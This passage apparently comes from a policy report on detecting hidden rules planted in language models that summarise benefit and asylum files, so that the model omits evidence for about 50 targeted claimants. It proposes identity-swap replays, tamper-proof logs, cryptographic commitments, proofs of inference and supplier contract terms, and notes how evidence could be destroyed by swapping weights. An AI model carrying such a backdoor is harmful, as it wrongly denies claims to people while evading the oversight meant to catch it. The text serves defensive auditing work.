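A court or tribunal could order the agency to make this comparison. None of the courts in the cases above ordered an identity swap or a replay of a language model, so this remedy is only a proposal. The right to test in *Banks* is the closest precedent. The order might work as follows:

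1. The agency restores the model version, system prompt, settings and documents it used for her claim.
2. It replays the unchanged file to check whether the recorded omission recurs.
3. An independent expert runs the file 20 times under her real name and 20 times under several pseudonyms.
4. The expert counts how often each set of summaries omits the complaints, and gives both sides the results.

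The replay matters because the supplier may have changed the model since the original decision. But if the omission recurred, the agency could still argue that the model handles this kind of file poorly whoever submits it, so the runs under other names are also needed to test that argument.

Suppose the model omits the complaints from 14 of the 20 summaries under her name and from none of the 20 under pseudonyms. If the name made no difference, the chance of all 14 omissions falling among her 20 summaries would be about one in 600,000. This result would be strong evidence that the model treats her differently, but it wouldn't show who planted the rule or why. The test, like any identity swap, would also miss a trigger that depends only on the facts of the case.

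The test would avoid most objections based on secrecy, since nobody outside the supplier would have to see the weights. It would also be cheap, and running the care worker's file 40 times would not affect anyone else's claim. The Houston school district had refused to recalculate individual teachers' scores because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, and other teachers' scores might have changed.

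To grant the order, a court would need a threshold that a claimant could realistically meet. If she had to show evidence of a hidden rule, almost nobody would qualify. A better test would be whether the summary leaves out a fact in the original file that could have changed the decision. She could show this by comparing the two documents, provided the agency gives her the summary.

A tribunal might also lack the power to make such an order. In Idaho, hearing officers could not even change a budget they thought was wrong. They could only send the case back to the official who had decided it.

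### Group cases, auditors and ombudsmen

Sixteen people were able to bring the Idaho case on behalf of about 3,600 because they challenged policies that applied to everyone in the programme. The 50 targets in the running example could hardly do the same, since they do not know about the rule or one another.

Claimants might have a better chance if they joined a case about something that affects all of them, such as the agency's failure to disclose that a model summarises their files. The lawyers could then ask for tests covering the whole group. But such cases are slow and expensive. The Idaho court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, and the case was not over.

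A lawsuit can also discourage an agency from looking for faults. An Idaho official testified that the department had intended to test its budget tool regularly but stopped on legal advice once the case began. The court eventually ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The order benefited people who had never complained, which an ordinary appeal would not have done.

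Auditors and ombudsmen can start a review without proof from a claimant. Michigan's Auditor General, for example, examined about 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings, according to Justia. That review worked because most of the findings were wrong. In the running example, a review of the same size could easily miss all 50 targets or mistake an affected summary for an ordinary error.

An auditor or ombudsman would therefore do better to test the model than to read files. Officials misled Australia's Ombudsman about the legality of Robodebt, but they could not so easily mislead an investigator who had direct access to the model and could run identity swaps.

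### Appeals or quality control?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much individual challenges can achieve in a system that decides huge numbers of claims. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that automation was weakening the protections people used to get from hearings. She proposed that agencies keep a record of the facts and rules behind each automated decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how they had relied on a computer's output. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a general right to challenge significant AI decisions, which they said would protect people's dignity as well as help to correct errors.

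Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), which was about welfare claims, that hearings and appeals do not ensure accurate decisions across a whole programme. He thought due process should require agencies to run proper quality control systems. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and people who are wrongly paid have no reason to.

The Idaho case supports this criticism. Almost 39% of the people in the programme had no legal guardian or conservator, and an experienced coordinator testified that none of her clients could handle an appeal without help. The court ordered the state to make sure each person had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut. This improved contestability (a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected), but people still had to notice that something was wrong.

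Quality control can fail too. Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues studied a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019). For nearly 15 years, the board had randomly selected 5% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of lawyers, who could point out legal errors before the decisions went out. Using data on almost 600,000 cases, they found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the decisions. They concluded that the board's target for accuracy had worked against correcting errors.

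A claimant who appeals knows what she told the agency, so she can notice that a refusal letter ignores her complaints, which a quality reviewer might miss. But she sees only her own case. An agency could make up for this by using successful appeals to decide which files to test.

### Testing overturned decisions

In the running example, 40,000 people appeal each year, including five of the 50 targets. Suppose 12,000 of them succeed, including all five targets. Looking for patterns in the tribunals' reasons would probably reveal nothing, because five rulings about overlooked evidence would not stand out among thousands.

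The agency could instead compare the ruling in each successful appeal with the summary the adjudicator had used. Suppose that in 1,200 cases, the fact that decided the appeal was in the original file but missing from the summary, and that one in every 240 of those files is a target. Targets would still be rare, but far more common than among all claims, where they are one in 20,000.

| Group of files | Number of files | Targets | Targets as a share |
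|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Appeals | 40,000 | 5 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Successful appeals | 12,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Successful appeals where the summary omitted the deciding fact | 1,200 | 5 | 1 in 240 |

The agency could then run each of the 1,200 files 20 times under the real name and 20 times under pseudonyms. Those 48,000 runs are 3% of what it would need to offer the same comparison to a tenth of the people it refuses. If it flagged a file, as before, when the model omitted the fact at least ten more times under the real name than under pseudonyms, it would again catch nearly all five. Even if the model were equally likely to include or omit the fact in each of the other files, there would be only one or two false alarms.

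Comparing the rulings with the summaries would take more work than the tests. At ten minutes each, 12,000 comparisons would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. The claimants would not have to suspect the model or ask for anything beyond their ordinary appeals.

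## What must an agency record, and demand of suppliers, for an audit to be possible?

An agency can compare a tribunal's ruling with the summary behind the original refusal only if it kept the summary, and it can rerun the claim only if it still has the model that wrote that summary. Three reviews of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, show how much depends on such records. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog independent of the IRS, carried out all three. Two examined how staff had selected organisations for extra scrutiny, and the third examined whether anybody had singled out two former FBI leaders.

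### Applications picked by name

In 2010, IRS staff in Cincinnati began searching applications for tax-exempt status for the words "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", which conservative campaign groups used in their names. They sent the matches to a team that checked for election campaigning, which the law restricts. TIGTA (2013) found that this kind of rule stayed in place for more than 18 months. The team did not refuse any of the applications, but it stopped work for 13 months, and 160 were still open in December 2012.

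TIGTA could read the search words because staff had written them down. Staff had also kept a list of the 298 applications they sent to the team. TIGTA found no sign of significant campaigning in 91 of the 296 with complete files. Officials disagreed and explained why those applications deserved a closer look, but staff had not recorded the reasons in the files at the time, so nobody could check the explanations. TIGTA recommended recording a reason for every selection. The IRS promised only to consider whether it could do so without slowing cases down. TIGTA replied that a brief note would hardly delay applications that had been open for 574 days on average.

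The team also changed the rule without permission. A director had replaced the names with more neutral criteria in July 2011, but in January 2012 the team went back to selecting applications by their policy positions, and managers took three months to find out. A casework agency would have the same problem if a contractor could edit a system prompt without leaving a dated record.

TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) examined 17 other criteria from the same office, including "Progressive" and "Occupy". The IRS had no list of the cases selected under 16 of them, so TIGTA had to search the case system for organisations with matching names, and narrowed the results to 146 political cases. It confirmed that staff had used the criteria in 83 of these, but could not tell for the other 63. Only three of the 21 former employees it approached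 agreed to an interview. TIGTA had also learned that the IRS left some training documents out of the material it supplied for the 2013 review.

### Two audits chosen by lottery

The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns in great detail to measure compliance with tax law. Its samples included James Comey's return for 2017 and Andrew McCabe's for 2019. Both men had led the FBI and clashed with President Trump. According to The Washington Times (2022), even taxpayers in the group with the highest odds had a 1 in 138 chance of selection for 2017 and 1 in 202 for 2019.

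TIGTA could test this selection properly because computer programs had made it. In its summary of the 2022 review, TIGTA (2023) reports that the programs worked as designed and contained no malicious code to force the selection of particular taxpayers. IRS researchers had also given a contractor the key decisions about the process before selecting any returns. An independent contractor later replicated the selection and confirmed it was random, according to Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds*.

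The review also found that a programming error dating from 2010 had made the random numbers restart at an earlier point in their file, as quoted in The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits*. As a result, some of the returns the IRS picked were not those its sampling plan would have produced.

A more serious gap came later, when the IRS cut its original samples of more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 because it lacked the resources to audit them all. Staff used new seeds to decide which returns to keep, but did not document the seeds beforehand. TIGTA warned that someone could have chosen a seed that kept a particular taxpayer in the sample.

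This would have been easy, because if every return had the same chance of staying, about 37%, a person who wanted to keep a particular return would have needed to try only about three seeds on average. Anyone who later reran the program with the recorded seed would get the same result and would not learn that somebody had tried others. TIGTA found no misconduct. Eric Toder, a former Treasury tax economist, told The Hill that he was 99.99% sure there had been no foul play, but that nobody could definitively rule it out.

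| Review | Records that existed | What TIGTA or others could redo | What stayed undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, political applications | Search words, a list of 298 cases, case files | A fresh reading of each file | Why staff picked each application |
| 2017, other criteria | The criteria, and a case list for one of the 17 | A search for matching names | Which cases the other 16 criteria had picked |
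| 2022, Comey and McCabe | Programs, sampling plan, decisions made in advance | The random selection | The new seeds, until after staff had used them |

### The records a replay needs

To replay a claim, an agency needs more records than the IRS lottery required, because a model's summary depends on much more than a program and a seed.

| Record | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
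| Exact input, including any audio | Whether the missing fact was in what the model read |
| Model version and a fingerprint of its weights | Whether this was the model the agency had tested |
| System prompt | Whether an instruction caused the omission |
| Filters, with the text before and after them | Whether the model or other software removed the fact |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood that day | Whether someone had edited the library |
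| Settings, seed, software and hardware | Whether a different result only reflects different conditions |
| Every output, including discarded ones | Whether somebody reran the file until the fact disappeared |
| The caseworker's edits | Whether a person deleted the fact |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, such as the file holding a model's weights. Changing even one weight would change the code, so Colorado's labour department could check every morning that nobody had replaced its model. The Home Office cannot calculate a fingerprint for GPT-4o because it does not hold the weights.

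These records take up little space. A 50-page transcript is roughly 150 kilobytes of text, so a million would fit on an ordinary hard disk. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and the agency needs only one copy of each version. A million hours of compressed speech would need around 14 terabytes.

The records also have to be hard to alter. Attackers who break into a system often rewrite its logs to hide what they did, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms*. Sending each entry immediately to a separate system, run by different people, makes this much harder. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers also keep tamper-proof logs, and that they record what training data they used and where it came from.

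### Why the same file can give a different summary

Even with complete records, a replay may not reproduce the original summary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes giving a large open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero so that it always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

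Rounding is the underlying cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A model can therefore summarise the same asylum case differently at a busy time of day than at midnight.

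*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences had a negligible effect on words to which a model gave a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A fact that the model is equally likely to include or omit is therefore the hardest to replay.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS has since added a similar mode to SGLang, its program for running open-weight models, and describes it in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, which enforces exact repeatability only for the requests that need it. Colorado could use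 any of these methods, but it would still have to keep the same software and type of processor, because changing either can alter the result.

An agency that depends on a supplier may have to rely on repeated runs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers from OpenAI's API still diverged at a few points even with a fixed seed. Suppose the agency replays the care worker's claim 20 times. If the model leaves out her complaints 70% of the time, about 14 of the summaries should omit them. If none do, the original omission was either a rare accident or caused by something that has since changed, such as the prompt.

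### Sealing the rule in advance

The undocumented seeds show why an agency should fix its procedure before it knows whom the procedure will affect. Kroll and colleagues aim for procedural regularity, which means that an agency applies the same procedure to everyone and has not designed it to disadvantage a particular person. In one of their examples, software that selects taxpayers for audit should not single people out by name, or by a combination of details such as postal code, gender and month of birth.

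One proposal is to use cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The agency calculates a short code from its decision rule and a secret key, then publishes the code, perhaps in a newspaper. The code reveals nothing about the rule, but the agency cannot later produce a different rule that matches it.

For each decision, the agency makes three commitments:

- A, to the rule
- B, to the person's data
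- C, to the outcome

The agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that applying A to B gives C without seeing any of the three. If the person challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes.

The same technique could have prevented the doubt about the IRS's seeds. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining a secret number that the agency has committed to in advance, a number that the applicant supplies, and an identifier that is difficult to change. Neither side can then steer the result by trying different seeds.

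An agency that uses commitments can still seal a meaningless file or destroy the key, though a court could then assume that the real record would have counted against the agency. Kroll and colleagues also warn that proving a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful. This limitation is serious for language models, because the weights are effectively the rule. In the running example, an agency could prove that it used the same weights and prompt for all million claimants, even though the model mistreated 50 of them.

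A commitment ties an audit to the decisions that follow. If auditors test a model and the agency then proves that it used that model for every claim, nobody can have replaced the weights or given one claimant a special prompt. In principle, a supplier could also prove the results of an identity swap, so the Home Office could trust that both summaries came from the same version of GPT-4o without seeing its weights.

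### How far these proofs now reach

Proofs of this kind used to be far too slow for large language models, but they are becoming practical. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one processor. The proof took more than 40 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a million short claims a year would cost about $64,000 and occupy three processors full-time.

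Sable is not yet ready for a 50-page transcript, which could contain 30,000 tokens or more. The longest text in Solberg's tests had 16,384 tokens. The proofs are also large, at about 140 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, so an agency might produce proofs only for a random sample of claims and for any that people contest.

Exact proofs also require a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. In one test, this version chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, so an agency would have to audit the whole-number version and use it in casework instead of the original.

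Sable suits open-weight models, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. But Anthropic has measured it on only 1,024 tokens at a time. It also accepts a reply that has been cut short, so a summary could lose its last paragraph and still pass the check.

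Methods that need less computation check less of the model's calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculations and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. An older full proof for a model of the same size took 388 seconds.

Proofs about training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of up to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Meta trained LLaMA-3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so nobody could use this method to prove that its training data contained no poisoned text.

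### What current rules require

Most government rules on AI require some records and some testing, but almost none require a search for hidden behaviour.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. An agency without access to the model can test it by sending queries and observing the answers. But AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision, and an agency could argue that a summary is not a principal basis.

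A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to write contracts that allow continuing tests and require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. The notice requirement may not cover a routine update to an existing model. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, concerns political neutrality in language models. The executive order behind it says agencies should, where practicable, avoid requiring suppliers to disclose model weights. That makes white-box audits harder to obtain, although a supplier could let an auditor examine the weights without handing them over.

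The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a search for hidden behaviour. For high-risk systems, it requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent and detect data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained models. It does not specify a test, and it describes the threat as unauthorised third parties, so a supplier could argue that the duty does not cover tampering by its own staff. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and both the supplier and the agency must usually keep the logs they control for at least six months. The proposed delay to the rules for high-risk systems would postpone these duties too.

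Six months is also too short a time to keep records, because many appeals take longer and a pattern among the people affected may take years to emerge. An agency should keep its records at least until the last possible appeal has ended.

In the United Kingdom, the government's *AI Playbook* mentions data poisoning as a security risk but does not tell departments to test for hidden rules. The Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the *Playbook*'s principles for its asylum tools, according to Alsherif and Deen. The Home Office referred to the tools' pilots in its explanation, but the *Playbook* came out before the department fully introduced either tool. The UK's public transparency records describe a tool, its model and its safeguards but contain nothing about individual cases, so they would not help an auditor replay one.

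Public auditors have guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, which published an AI accountability framework in 2021, and from audit offices in five European countries, which wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning. Both publications emphasise documentation, performance and bias.

| Rules or guidance | Main records | Accuracy or fairness tests | Search for hidden behaviour |
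|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum on AI use | Test results and impact assessments | Required for high-impact AI | Not required |
| US memorandum on purchasing | Contract terms | Contracts should allow them | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs | Required for high-risk systems | Partly, through measures against poisoning |
| UK *Playbook* and transparency records | Public description of the tool | Recommended | Not required |
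| Public auditors' guidance | Documentation of data, model and monitoring | Recommended | Not specified |

An agency could comply with nearly all of these and still miss the 50 people. Banerjee and Aarne point out that no established framework defines security levels or gives practical guidance for keeping AI systems free of tampering, and they want the US standards institute, NIST, to write one.

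### What to demand from a supplier

Until the rules change, an agency has to get what it needs through its contracts. The most urgent problem is that a supplier can update a model without telling the agency. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). It supplies a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help customers track changes. If the fingerprint changes, the Home Office knows that something has changed. An unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence that nothing has, because the supplier issues it and the customer cannot check it against the model's weights.

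An agency could also run the same hundred test files every day and look for changes. That would probably reveal a new model, but not a new rule about one claimant.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different hosting companies. They may compress the weights or format the prompts in their own way. The agency therefore needs to control the whole system, and its contract should require the supplier to:

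- keep the agency on a fixed version until it has tested the replacement;
- keep retired versions available until the last possible appeal has ended;
- commit to the weights, prompt and filters before each version goes live;
- permit large-scale testing under real and invented names, without advance notice;
- let an outside auditor examine the weights in a secure room;
- disclose where the training data came from and who could change the model;
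- preserve evidence and cooperate if a test finds something.

A supplier may refuse some of these terms, especially access to its weights. The agency can then choose an open-weight model, or use the supplier's model only for tasks where an omission could not affect a decision.

### Who should run the audit

The auditor should be independent of both the supplier and the agency. The person who planted a hidden rule might work for the supplier, and the agency may not want to learn that it has wrongly refused people. For most high-risk systems, including those for benefits and asylum, the AI Act lets suppliers assess their own compliance.

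TIGTA is a good model in that it reports to Congress as well as to the Treasury Secretary and can publish findings that the IRS dislikes. But its independence did not help when the IRS failed to hand over training documents or had never made a list of cases. For the Comey and McCabe audits, the IRS itself hired the contractor who replicated the selection, but the result is more convincing because TIGTA examined the programs separately.

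An auditor of casework models should therefore receive the logs directly from the system, and choose the names and the timing of the tests. The agency's technical staff can help set up the tests but should not know which results the auditor will follow up. Parliament or a separate public body should pay for the work, so that the auditor does not lose the next contract over an unwelcome report.

### Privacy and cost

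The logs would be an attractive target because an asylum agency's archive, for example, would contain complete accounts of persecution and the names of relatives still in danger. Staff might also copy entries elsewhere, as happened with the Dutch fraud list. The agency should encrypt each record, split the keys between two organisations and log every viewing. It should also delete records when the appeal period ends, unless an investigation needs them.

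Commitments can reduce the amount of data that has to leave the agency. An outside body could hold only the codes and use them to check a file when somebody contests it. A commitment includes a random key, which protects short entries such as case numbers. If the agency used a simple fingerprint instead, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all possible case numbers and look for a match.

Computing is a small part of the cost. Solberg's figures imply that running the 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens costs about 0.15 cents, so the 3.6 million runs needed to screen every claimant would cost around $5,000. The true figure would be higher, because writing a summary is slower than reading a file, but even ten times as much would be about one adjudicator's annual salary. Keeping old versions of a supplier's model available and paying people who can interpret the results would probably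 cost much more.

### When a test finds something

Before running the test, an agency should decide what it will do if the result is positive, and give that plan to the auditor. Otherwise officials will decide whether to disclose a positive result when they have the most reason to hide it.

The auditor should first copy the logs, prompts, filters and, where possible, the weights. If the supplier finds out too early, someone there could replace the model and remove the only proof. The auditor should then repeat the test on new files, using a threshold fixed in advance.

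Meanwhile, caseworkers can protect the people concerned by reading their original files in full. The auditor should mix the flagged names with others, because giving caseworkers a list of only the flagged names would reveal the investigation. If the result holds up, the agency should stop using the model for decisions, even if nobody yet knows whether the cause was deliberate.

The auditor can next look for the cause by running the same file without the system prompt, then without the filters, and then on an earlier version of the model. If the omission disappears at one of these steps, the investigators know where to look and whose access to examine. The agency may need to involve the police before it questions anyone.

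The agency also has to work out when the problem began. It can test each stored version until it finds the earliest one with the rule, then reopen the decisions of people affected since that version came into use. It should tell those people what happened, and warn other agencies that use the same model. If the model helped someone win a claim, an official should reconsider the evidence, but should not assume that the person knew about the rule.
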